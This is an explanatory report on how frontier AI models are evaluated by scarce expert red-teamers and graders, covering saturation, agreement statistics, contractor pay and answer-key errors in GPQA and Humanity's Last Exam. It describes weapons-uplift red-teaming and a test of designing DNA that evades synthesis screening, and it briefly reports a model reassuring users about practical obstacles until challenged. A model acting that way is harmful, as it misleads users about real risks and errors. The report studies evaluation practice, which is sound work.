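# Relying on a small pool of elite experts to evaluate frontier AI models

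## What do expert evaluators do, and why are they needed?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers test each new one before release, and outside organisations test some too. A computer can do much of this testing alone, by putting stored questions to the model and comparing its replies with stored answers, but the rest needs people. Expert evaluators are people with advanced knowledge of a field, such as virology, law or mathematics, who search models for dangerous behaviour, write test questions, or grade work that no program can check.

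Red-teaming is the search for dangerous or faulty behaviour before others find it. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with the model, describes a typical case. Specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity worked with the model, usually an earlier version without its safeguards, and tried to develop catastrophic weapons scenarios. They scored the results for "uplift", meaning how much the model helped, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give), and for feasibility from 0 to 3. The biologists' median uplift score was 2, the level at which a model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

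Writing test questions is slower work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, or items, with a scoring method and usually an answer key. GPQA, a set of advanced science questions from late 2023, is a well-known example. Its makers wanted questions that a person with full web access could not simply look up. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, says that several experts reviewed each question and that the experts also tried to answer one another's questions, which showed the makers that physicists could not solve the chemistry ones.

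Experts grade an AI's output when it is an essay, a proof or a design. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, two judges mark every proof against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and extend the rubric when unexpected solutions turn up. Google had its model's proofs entered anonymously and marked in the same way. In other tests, graders compare the output with another answer instead of using a rubric. For the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, graders see the customer's brief and the work the customer accepted, and judge whether the AI's version would have satisfied the customer.

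### Why ordinary crowd workers cannot do this

For years, researchers who needed human judgments bought them from crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks through online platforms. This works well for labelling photographs. It breaks down, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue, once the verdict depends on knowledge of a field: a novice who reads a medical answer may notice its tone and length, while a clinician looks at whether it has judged the urgency correctly. (The paper comes from Forum AI, which builds automated graders out of expert judgments and so has a stake in the point.)

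Grading answers to legal questions takes legal expertise. *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of whether an employer can fire someone for telling a coworker their salary. A model's answer may share hardly a phrase with the reference answer and still be legally equivalent, so the grader has to know which differences matter. Lawyers who can do this charge many times a crowd worker's rate. Most legal benchmarks therefore use multiple choice, which is cheap to score but leaves out much of what lawyers do, namely finding the relevant rule and applying it to the facts.

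The Mythos 5.1 tests give more direct evidence. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and gave doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. It reassured users about practical obstacles until challenged, then readily revised its plan. Users tended to carry the errors forward unless they knew what to challenge. A non-expert red-teamer could come away from the same session greatly overrating the plan.

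It is less clear how narrow the expertise has to be. In a separate exercise, five teams with access to the model planned a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that a capable model can make up for some of the specialist knowledge that experts in a neighbouring field lack, though five teams is a very small sample. The generalists all had doctorates, so the result does not support using crowd workers.

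### Saturation

Demand for experts would be modest if a good test lasted. Benchmarks wear out, however, because leading models come to score so high that the test no longer separates them. This is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require two things of a saturated benchmark: the top models are statistically indistinguishable, and their scores lie close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. (If the top models bunch together at a low score, the authors speak of stagnation, which a better generation of models may end.)

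The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, the difference expected from noise. The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to noise and near 0 when it is large. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on a test of 400 questions. The calculation uses the square root of the number of questions, here 20, instead of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the analysis. The standard error is then about 10 percentage points, R is about 0.2 and the index is 0.96, which falls in the band labeled "very high".

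On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated. That count depends on using the square root of the number of questions. With all 400 questions counted, the index in the example drops to 0.44, which is only "moderate". When they made the same change across their data, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, but the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed. The finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore more reliable than the "nearly half" figure.

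Benchmarks curated by experts took longer to saturate. The experts may not be the reason, because these benchmarks also differed in age from the others, and older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions secret made little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

Why should saturation push tests towards specialist knowledge in particular? Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model. They write the discriminating power of an item as

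φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of frontier models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to it. The function φ peaks at zero. An item is therefore most informative when its difficulty is about level with the best models: if it is much easier they all solve it, and if it is much harder they all fail. As c rises the informative items are ever harder ones, and fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang add that the cost of such items climbs at an increasing rate. This is an assumption of their model and not a result of it, plausible as it is.

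The history of the best-known tests fits this pattern. MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, was the standard general benchmark through 2023, until frontier models passed 90%. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists its successors as MMLU-Pro, which is a harder version, then GPQA, then Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions no model tested at its release had answered correctly. Burnham estimates that GPQA lasted about two years. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) records that by August 2026, developers of frontier models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer reported MMLU scores. Developers can, however, leave out a score for reasons other than a test becoming too easy.

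Designers now aim to make new benchmarks far too hard for current models. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that frontier models initially score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. Even a carefully chosen difficulty level goes out of date quickly. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a Taiwanese knowledge test, used questions on the border between passing and failing for the models available on 24 August 2026, and its stated difficulty remained accurate for about six weeks. The test continued to rank models correctly after that, with a gap of 91 points between the best and the worst.

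At least in some fields, evaluators can get around the shortage of task authors. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and from watching it run. Evaluators can make the task harder by picking a bigger program, and a computer checks the result, so nobody has to know more than the model does. But this only works where a machine can verify success. It can't verify legal advice, or a plan for a weapon that nobody will build to test.

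Tests for danger have saturated too. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test where human experts averaged 0.221, and on both of the longer virology tasks it passed 0.80, the score Anthropic treats as notable. Such tests can no longer show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes a drift from formal tests to "largely vibe checks". That phrase is unfair to the red-teamers, who do work to a rubric, but evaluation does now rely less on formal tests and more on expert judgment.

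### Where the verdicts go

Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold, called CB-2, for models that a well-resourced team could use to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon instead of recruiting "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Applying the threshold means comparing a model with elite experts, and probably only such experts can make that comparison. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards, and limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

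Such a verdict can also inform the assessment of later models. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model below CB-2 as well, partly because it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with the conclusion but criticized how heavily it depended on subjective evaluations, which may have involved fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemistry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted the same decision for the next model in November and asked what number would have changed it. The published rubric includes no such number; it defines a score of 4 but not how many experts would have to give it.

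Expert verdicts also reach regulators. External evaluators contribute to risk findings and launch decisions under Anthropic's framework for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. Benchmark scores reach a wider audience. Esposito and Zhang note that these scores appear in press releases, regulatory filings and public rankings of competing systems, where readers see a single percentage and nothing about the people who wrote the answer key.

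### Agreement and validity

If so much depends on a few people's judgment, it matters whether other qualified people would have judged the same way. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two graders give the same verdict. It overstates how consistent graders are when they give one verdict most of the time, because they often match by chance.

Take two graders who each mark 100 answers. Each passes 80 of them, and they agree on 80. Had they handed out passes at random in those proportions, both would have passed 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both would have failed 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance alone gives 68% agreement. Kappa is agreement corrected for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

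κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The low figure in the example is less surprising given that both graders passed 70 answers, both failed 10, and they split on the remaining 20. The second grader failed only half of the 20 answers that the first failed, and in safety work, failures are usually what evaluators are looking for. Kappa also depends on the pass rate. If each grader had passed half the answers, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6, so figures from tests with very different pass rates are not directly comparable. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can be interpreted in much the same way. Two experts whom Goldfarb and colleagues asked to judge the neutrality of AI news answers reached an alpha of 0.72.

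Basic kappa treats all disagreements as equal, which suits pass-or-fail verdicts but not a scale like the one for uplift, where raters who give 0 and 3 disagree much more than raters who give 3 and 4. For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated rather than from the raters or noise. If differences between answers account for 4 units of variance, differences between harsh and lenient raters for 1, and noise for 1, the ICC is 4/6, or about 0.67. If the same raters score answers that are closer together in quality, with a variance of 1 instead of 4, the ICC falls to 1/3 even though the raters have not changed.

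None of these numbers measures validity, which is whether the verdicts are right. Two graders who learned the same mistaken rule will agree perfectly. A fixed scoring procedure can also be consistent and still give wrong verdicts. Anthropic uses one in an automated test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening of companies that make DNA to order, and warns that it may reject some workable designs and pass others that would never yield a functioning virus.

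Disagreement between experts does not always mean that someone has made a mistake. Goldfarb and colleagues allow for "reasonable pluralism", cases in which competent people differ at a deep level, and they settle these by asking a larger group and, if necessary, taking a majority vote. The resulting label is easiest to check when there is eventually an outcome to compare it with, such as whether a patient recovers or a program runs. Goldfarb and colleagues also cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition deserves trust where the field has learnable regularities and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A virologist has had plenty of feedback on experiments, but probably none on whether a chatbot's advice would enable a stranger to build a working weapon.

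## How scarce are qualified experts, and what do they cost?

Tens of thousands of people with degrees or professional licences do paid work on AI models, but perhaps only a handful can judge a particular hard question, such as whether an unpublished synthesis route would work.

Most of the larger group find the work through data-labour firms, which recruit professionals as contractors and sell what they produce to AI developers. Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Its rival Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, which extracts an investigation by the journalist Josh Dzieza, gives both figures. Both are the firms' own counts, and Scale's includes anyone who has finished college. Platforms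 built for ordinary crowd work have also moved towards experts. They now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

The industry is young. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment service, and in October 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) reports that Handshake, a job site for students and graduates that moved into the same business, increased its annualized revenue from $550 million to over $1 billion in the first four months of 2026. It also reports that Mercor pays more than $4 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors, or about $133 each. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives Mercor's average rate in October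 as $110 an hour. At that rate, the average contractor gets a little over an hour of paid work a day. If Mercor pays out that much seven days a week, its contractors do the work of roughly 6,400 people on forty-hour weeks. This estimate is rough because the two figures are three months apart, but the headcount clearly overstates how much expert time is available.

Even a large pool of experts may not include the one a developer needs. Mercor recently advertised for a physicist specializing in general relativity and a physician who knows the Rwandan primary care system. Each added requirement shrinks the pool. Suppose 1,000 people worldwide work in some subfield, one in five of them knows the technique a question depends on, one in five of those could spot a subtle error in it, and one in four of those is free and willing this month. That leaves ten people, and a panel of three would take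 nearly a third of them. Anthropic used a panel of that size, three chemists, in its weapons tests of Mythos 5.1, though it may have had reasons other than a shortage of chemists.

### Pay by field

The rates that make headlines are the top ones. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers, in Bloomberg figures that PYMNTS relays. A wider sample looks more modest. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which collects listings from other firms' job boards, had 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026. The median advertised rate was $50 an hour and the typical range was $35 to $150. For coding work, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60. (The site earns a commission on some sign-ups.)

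In *The AI Training Rate Card*, AITraining.jobs computes the median rate each platform advertises in each field, using listings between 7 November and 4 December 2026. The table shows the lowest and highest of these medians.

| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 15 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 17 |
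| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 18 |

For roles open to US residents, the median rate across all platforms is $90 an hour, both in red-teaming and AI safety and in mathematics and science. For red-teaming, the median is $50 at Mercor and $150 at AfterQuery, a smaller firm.

Part of the spread in pay comes from platforms hiring in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, pay for law, medicine and finance together varies 12.5-fold, from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. The categories are broad enough that one can include both a nurse who checks transcripts and a cardiologist who writes diagnostic cases, so the gap does not show that one platform pays twelve times as much as another for the same skill.

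Advertised rates are also a poor guide to what people earn. The payroll company Deel reports that 30.3% of AI trainers earn $15 to $20 an hour and only 6.1% earn $100 or more. ZipRecruiter's *Ai Training Expert Jobs (NOW HIRING)* (2026) gave a US average of $40.50 an hour in June for jobs labeled "AI training expert". EconoTimes notes that a listing does not show how steadily a contractor can get paid hours.

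### Working conditions

Unsteady work is one of the main complaints in Dzieza's article "You Could Be Next", which The Verge and New York Magazine published in early 2026. He interviewed more than 30 workers, most of them under pseudonyms. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) published a translation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, in October 2026. Contractors at Mercor sign a contract, go through a background check and install monitoring software. They then write questions, ideal answers and rubrics for a developer they know only as "the client".

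One of them, a former content marketer called Katya in the article, liked her first project, but managers suspended it two days after she joined and then cancelled it. A later project was almost identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to find questions that the model answered incorrectly, in the same amount of time. Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to said that over time requirements increased, time limits got shorter and pay fell. A television writer turned off the tracking software while he read his instructions so that he would look faster, and he worked unpaid when he ran over the time limit. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes another passage from the article, in which workers swap tips on how to stay awake.

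This affects what the buyer of an evaluation gets. One retail specialist's time limit for each task was cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Although her client had paid for human expertise, she began asking chatbots how to change a question so that they would fail it, and then asked another chatbot whether the result read as if an AI had written it. The firms say they monitor workers to record hours and to prevent this kind of AI use, and a spokeswoman said some contractors had used AI to rate AI output, according to Futurism. Shorter time limits seem likely to make such use more common.

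Most of the people in Dzieza's article come from writing, media and business, and a $400-an-hour attorney may well have an easier time. But the work can be hard on academic scientists too. Amanda Brown, an assistant professor of biology in Texas who worked for both Mercor and Handshake, described growing hours and tighter deadlines in an interview that Human Resources Director cites.

### Competition for the same people

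Training models takes far more expert labour than testing them, and both draw on the same workforce. Mercor's advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for a single contract that covers both, with work that will "help benchmark and improve" a lab's models. A more specialized advertisement, AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, offers $80 to $90 an hour to design and review benchmarks in mineral exploration.

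The same rubric can grade a model in a test or supply the reward signal during training. Once a developer has trained on it, it is much less useful as a test. A university group or non-profit that wants a new set of hard questions is therefore bidding against companies that have spent billions of dollars on such material and can use it to improve their products.

Developers also want to hire some of these experts. A contractor paid $100 an hour would make $200,000 in a year if they could find 2,000 hours of work, with no benefits or notice period. Frontier developers pay experienced researchers well above that, plus shares. An expert who takes such a job can still test models, but only as a developer's employee.

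Evaluation work also takes time away from an expert's own research. A radiologist can do an hour of data work after a shift and compare the two rates of pay directly. For a professor with a permanent post, that work means an unwritten paper or a late grant application, and an extra $100 hardly makes up for that. The people best able to judge a result at the edge of their field are probably the ones busiest producing such results.

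The law also restricts the pool in a few fields. The US Atomic Energy Act makes information on nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone produces it. To check a model's answer against this information, a grader needs a security clearance and an official reason to see it. People with both work mostly for government agencies and weapons laboratories, so a developer has to ask an agency for their help, as Anthropic did with the National Nuclear Security Administration. Even a willing agency may be unable to tell the developer which parts of an answer were correct. Biology is more open, since much of the relevant knowledge is in published journals.

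### The benchmark ceiling

Esposito and Zhang turn this kind of scarcity into an economic model, which they call the benchmark ceiling. They treat a benchmark score as a noisy signal of how good a model really is:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here s is the score, q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias (for instance, from questions that have leaked into training data), and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, the sum of how well each item separates the leading models, weighted by the item's importance. The noise has variance σ²/B², so if validity halves, the variance quadruples and the typical error doubles, say from 2 points to 4.

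An unchanged test becomes less valid as models improve, because the easier items no longer distinguish between them. Leaks strengthen this effect, since easy items are more likely to be widely available online. The remaining signal comes from the hardest items.

The next assumption is that replacement questions become increasingly expensive to produce. If a question of difficulty θ cost 10θ² dollars, one of difficulty 10 would cost $1,000, one of difficulty 20 would cost $4,000 and one of difficulty 30 would cost $9,000. The models' first ten-point advance would add $3,000 to the price of a useful question, and the next would add $5,000.

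Private benchmarks get too little investment even if experts are plentiful, because whoever pays for a good benchmark gets only part of the benefit. Regulators, customers and rival developers can all use the scores. Suppose that after I units of investment, one more unit costs I and is worth 100 − I to society. The best level for society is 50 units, where cost and value are equal. A producer who gets 20% of the value stops at about 17 units, where 0.2 × (100 − I) = I.

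That last step is standard public-goods economics, and it is convincing for public benchmarks but applies less well to private ones. A developer that uses a secret test to decide what to train next keeps most of the benefit, so it may invest heavily in tests that nobody else sees.

The claim that costs accelerate is harder to accept. The evidence offered for it is pay data from micro1, a data-labour firm, on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Workers in the top quarter for task difficulty and rare credentials earned 35 to 50% more, while those doing routine tasks earned hardly any more. With field, credentials and experience held constant, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

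The data show that harder work pays better, but not that the gap widens as tasks get harder. A cost that rose in a straight line with difficulty would also produce a gap between the top and bottom quarters. The premium also applies only to the hourly rate, while the cost of a usable question depends as well on how many hours it takes and how many drafts fail. A 50% premium is hardly prohibitive, since it would raise a rate of $100 an hour to $150.

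Esposito and Zhang's paper also has a conflict of interest. Its biographical note identifies Esposito as the chief economist of micro1, which sells expert labour and published the paper on its own website in July 2026. The company would benefit from a finding that elite judgment is scarce, underfunded and impossible to replace with cheaper labour. Anyone can check the algebra, but the pay data come from micro1's own platform.

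A deeper problem is that Esposito and Zhang assume questions that are harder for AI take better experts to write. That is often true, but AI models also fail at tasks people find easy. Dzieza's article, in the translation at 凤凰网, describes models that can pass an advanced physics exam but tell a traveller to change between two rail lines that never meet. Any local passenger could write that question. Tests built from such weaknesses would cost little and stay informative for a while, but they wouldn't measure whether a model can do a virologist's job.

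The paper also uses the term "evaluative 1%" for practitioners who can write frontier questions. The figure is a label carried over from an earlier paper and has not been measured. These practitioners need deep knowledge of their field, judgment that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with how AI fails, and skill in designing tests. The first two take years to acquire. An able specialist could probably learn the other two in weeks, so some of the scarcity may be due to a lack of training.

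### What one round of grading costs

Grading is easier to price than question-writing. Take a test of 220 tasks, the size of the public part of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of work from real occupations. Three experts each compare the model's work with a human professional's on every task, taking about an hour each time, at $100 an hour:

220 × 3 × 1 hour × $100 = $66,000

This is the cost of testing one model once. It excludes the platform's fee, training graders and writing the tasks. Writing the tasks can be expensive in itself. Humanity's Last Exam offered a $500,000 prize pool for its questions. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following costs.

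| Assumption changed | Cost per model |
|---|---|
| None | $66,000 |
| $50 an hour, the median for all AI training roles | $33,000 |
| $180 an hour, the top platform median for medicine | $118,800 |
| $400 an hour, the top rate for attorneys | $264,000 |
| Five graders per task | $110,000 |
| Ten graders per task | $220,000 |

The annual cost rises in proportion to the number of models evaluated. At the basic rate, evaluating four models a year costs $264,000, and evaluating one a month costs $792,000 a year. With five graders at $180 an hour, the monthly schedule costs about $2.4 million a year. If graders compare every model directly with every other, the cost grows faster than the number of models. Five models make ten pairs, so a full round costs $660,000.

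These sums are small for a frontier developer. Mercor alone pays its contractors $66,000 about every 24 minutes. For an academic group, that amount is a significant expense that it could hardly repeat for every model release.

A shortage of experts also limits how quickly grading can be done. The basic design takes 660 hours of grading, which thirty graders working 20 hours a week would finish in just over a week. If only three people in the world were qualified, each would have to grade for 220 hours, which would take 11 weeks at the same pace. By comparison, Anthropic published its safety documents for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. Doubling the three experts' pay would not get the results out in time unless it persuaded them to set aside all their other work.

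### Is talent really the bottleneck?

Qualified experts are arguably not scarce in most professions. Graduates are struggling to find work. In August 2025, Handshake had 16% fewer job postings than a year before, and each drew 26% more applications, according to the extract at beSpacific. Futurism reports that Mercor once dropped thousands of data workers and then rehired them for a similar project at considerably lower pay. That would be hard to do if such workers were scarce.

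Gaps in existing benchmarks also suggest a lack of money more than a lack of people. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that only 208 of 923 US occupations have at least one task covered by five or more benchmark prompts. Coverage includes 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 9 of 62 in education and library work and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The United States has millions of teachers and nurses, so a shortage of people who understand the work can't explain those gaps. The map counts only 29 benchmarks, all public and designed for AI agents, so it misses many medical question sets. Mercor also stands to gain from reporting gaps because it wants to sell the missing tests. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if benchmark builders chose fields with more commercial interest.

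When a platform cuts pay and shortens deadlines, people with better options leave first, and they are likely to include the strongest experts. A platform can therefore have more applicants than it needs at $50 an hour and still lack the few people qualified to handle a hard question. In the narrowest fields, higher pay can persuade existing experts to work more hours, but training new ones takes years.

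Vetting may be the tightest constraint. Contrary Research reports that Mercor had helped employers assess more than 468,000 applicants by February 2025, and that it had around 50 staff not long before. It could handle so many because software does most of the screening. An applicant for the Mercor generalist job submits a résumé, talks to an AI interviewer for three minutes and then takes a short paid assessment. That may be enough to establish that someone has a chemistry degree and writes clearly. To test whether the applicant can catch a subtle mistake in a frontier model's chemistry, the recruiter needs test cases with known correct answers, which must come from an expert who can already catch such mistakes.

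## How reliable are the answers experts write for the hardest questions?

Vetting an expert or scoring a model against known answers requires trusting the person who wrote those answers. If the answer key is wrong, a correct reply loses the point. The two best-known sets of expert-written questions, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, contain only questions with a single correct answer. Experts should agree on these more easily than on open-ended work, but they still dispute many of the answers in the keys.

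### GPQA

In 2023, GPQA collected 546 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Two other experts in the question writer's field tried to answer each question, and the writer could revise it once, after the first expert commented. Three skilled people from other fields then tried it with unrestricted web access. They were offered large bonuses for correct answers and spent an average of more than 35 minutes per question. Writers earned one bonus when the experts in their field chose the answer in the key and another when the people from other fields did not, so a writer whose key was wrong usually earned less. Experts made almost $100 an hour, and the whole set cost about $120,000, or roughly $220 a question.

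The experts matched the answer key only 65% of the time. In a quarter of the mismatches, they later identified a mistake of their own. Counting those answers as correct adds about 9 points (a quarter of 35) and raises the figure to 74%. Up to 26% of the questions may therefore be flawed, though the true share is probably lower because some experts will have been wrong without noticing. The outsiders scored 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

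Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the makers selected for expert agreement. To be included, a question needed both experts to match the answer key, or one to match it while the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Most of the outsiders also had to answer it incorrectly.

Keeping only the questions on which two experts both choose the keyed answer removes many flawed ones. Suppose 26 of 100 questions are flawed and experts can only guess on those. With four options, both experts would match the key by luck one time in 16, so between one and two flawed questions would survive. If each expert independently gets 80% of the sound questions right, both would be right on 64%, or about 47 of the 74. The share of flawed questions would fall from 26% to about 3%. This calculation assumes that the experts guess independently and do not share the question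 writer's misconceptions. GPQA suggests that experts rarely matched a faulty key by mistake, but it does not measure how often this happened.

Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, lists the experts' 65% score next to the Diamond subset, but the benchmark's makers reported it for the full set. LabIndex, a site that summarizes benchmarks, gives the experts' score on Diamond as 81.3%.

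An expert can sometimes identify the intended answer to a flawed question. One GPQA physics question asked for the Kraus operators of a quantum state, but these operators describe a process that acts on states, so a state has none. The question also had a wrong coefficient. The second expert to check it pointed out the wording error, but too late for a revision. A physicist who contacted GPQA's makers after publication could still work out which option they wanted from the mathematical conditions that the correct option had to satisfy.

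This may help explain some of the latest scores. GPT-6 Astra reached 96.3% on Diamond, and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated". LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of Diamond's questions, or about 16, may be invalid. A model that answered every sound question correctly and guessed on those 16 would score about 94%. GPT-6 Astra missed only about seven questions, so if the estimate is right, it matched the answer key on at least nine invalid ones. Either the estimate is too high, or many of the flaws are like the one in the physics question, or the model saw the answers in training. GPQA's makers foresaw another possibility, that beyond a certain score models would improve mainly by getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes.

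### How Humanity's Last Exam came about

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI wanted a test that would last longer than GPQA. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity's Last Exam* how they built it with more than 1,000 contributors. The $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Everyone else with an accepted question could become a co-author.

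Contributors submitted each question with its answer and a short rationale for the answer. Software then put the question to several leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed it, but a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed this screening and went to reviewers with graduate degrees. The final set contains 2,500 questions.

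The reviewers concentrated on whether the question met the guidelines and did not have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes. This is a much weaker check than GPQA's, where the experts had to answer the questions themselves. On questions that should take a specialist an hour, five minutes is enough to notice bad wording or an obvious slip, but hardly enough to find an error midway through a derivation.

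The rule is easier to understand given what a full check would have cost. Having two experts each spend an hour on every one of the 2,500 final questions, at $100 an hour, would have cost $500,000, as much as the whole prize pool. Checking all 13,000 candidate questions that way would have cost $2.6 million, assuming the organisers could find two qualified people for each one.

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) relied on the public for part of the checking. It reports that a "bug bounty", which rewarded people for reporting errors, ran until 21 March 2025, and that the organisers removed every error that participants correctly flagged. The organisers also looked for questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it, checked those by hand and dropped the ones that were easy to look up. They fixed the set at 2,500 questions in April, and models scored about the same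 on it as on the earlier version.

### Why filtering out easy questions lets in wrong answers

Adversarial filtering keeps only the questions that current models get wrong. This removes easy questions, but a model is also marked wrong when its answer is correct and the answer key isn't, or when it reads an ambiguous question differently from its author. The filter therefore discards most sound questions and keeps nearly all the faulty ones.

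The organisers' own numbers give an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that 4% of the 70,000 submissions had a wrong key and that all of these got through. That makes 2,800 bad questions among the 13,000 that went to reviewers, or 22%. An error rate that most exam boards could live with has become more than five times as high, without anybody having grown more careless. (The real figures must differ somewhat. Some of the 70,000 attempts were probably rewrites of the same question, and models sometimes share the author's mistake, in which case the filter removes the bad question.)

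The problem gets worse as models improve. In the example, the models solved about 85% of the sound questions. If they had solved 95%, the filter would have kept only 5% of the sound questions but all the bad ones, and 45% of the remaining questions would have had wrong answer keys. Anyone who filters new questions against the models of late 2026 has to check the remaining ones much more carefully than the organisers did in 2024.

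MMLU, an older general test, is a rough comparison because its makers did not filter their questions in this way. Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that 63 keys were wrong, or 1.2% of the questions tested, and that the answer the models shared was right in 61 cases. This is a minimum, because the method misses any wrong key that the models agree with, but it is far below every estimate for Humanity's Last Exam.

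### What the audits counted

The highest early estimate came from FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research. It noticed errors in the exam's biology and chemistry questions when it tried its literature-searching agent on them. Its audit, which combined AI analysis with human review, found published evidence against the official answer for 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only questions in those fields. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

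Checking an answer against the published literature is sensible but has limits. Papers can be out of date, and a contributor at the edge of a field may know more than has been published. FutureHouse also has an interest in the result, since its agents answer from the literature and lose points whenever the answer key contradicts it.

Phan and colleagues did their own checks of how often experts disagreed with the answer key, and in a revised version of their paper they reported a rate of 15.4% for the whole test. In a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. The organisers have an interest in defending their benchmark, and Scale AI sells expert-written data.

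The estimated error rate depends heavily on how many reviewers must object before an answer counts as wrong. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly object to 3% of sound answers. At least one of them will object to about 9% of the sound answers, but two or more will object to only about 0.3%. If a single objection is enough, many sound answers will therefore be rejected. But on very specialized questions, a majority rule may overrule the only reviewer who works on the subject. The 25% figure is close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range, 25.3%. Much of the disagreement between the two groups seems to be about how much reviewers' objections should count against an answer, although the groups did not examine exactly the same questions.

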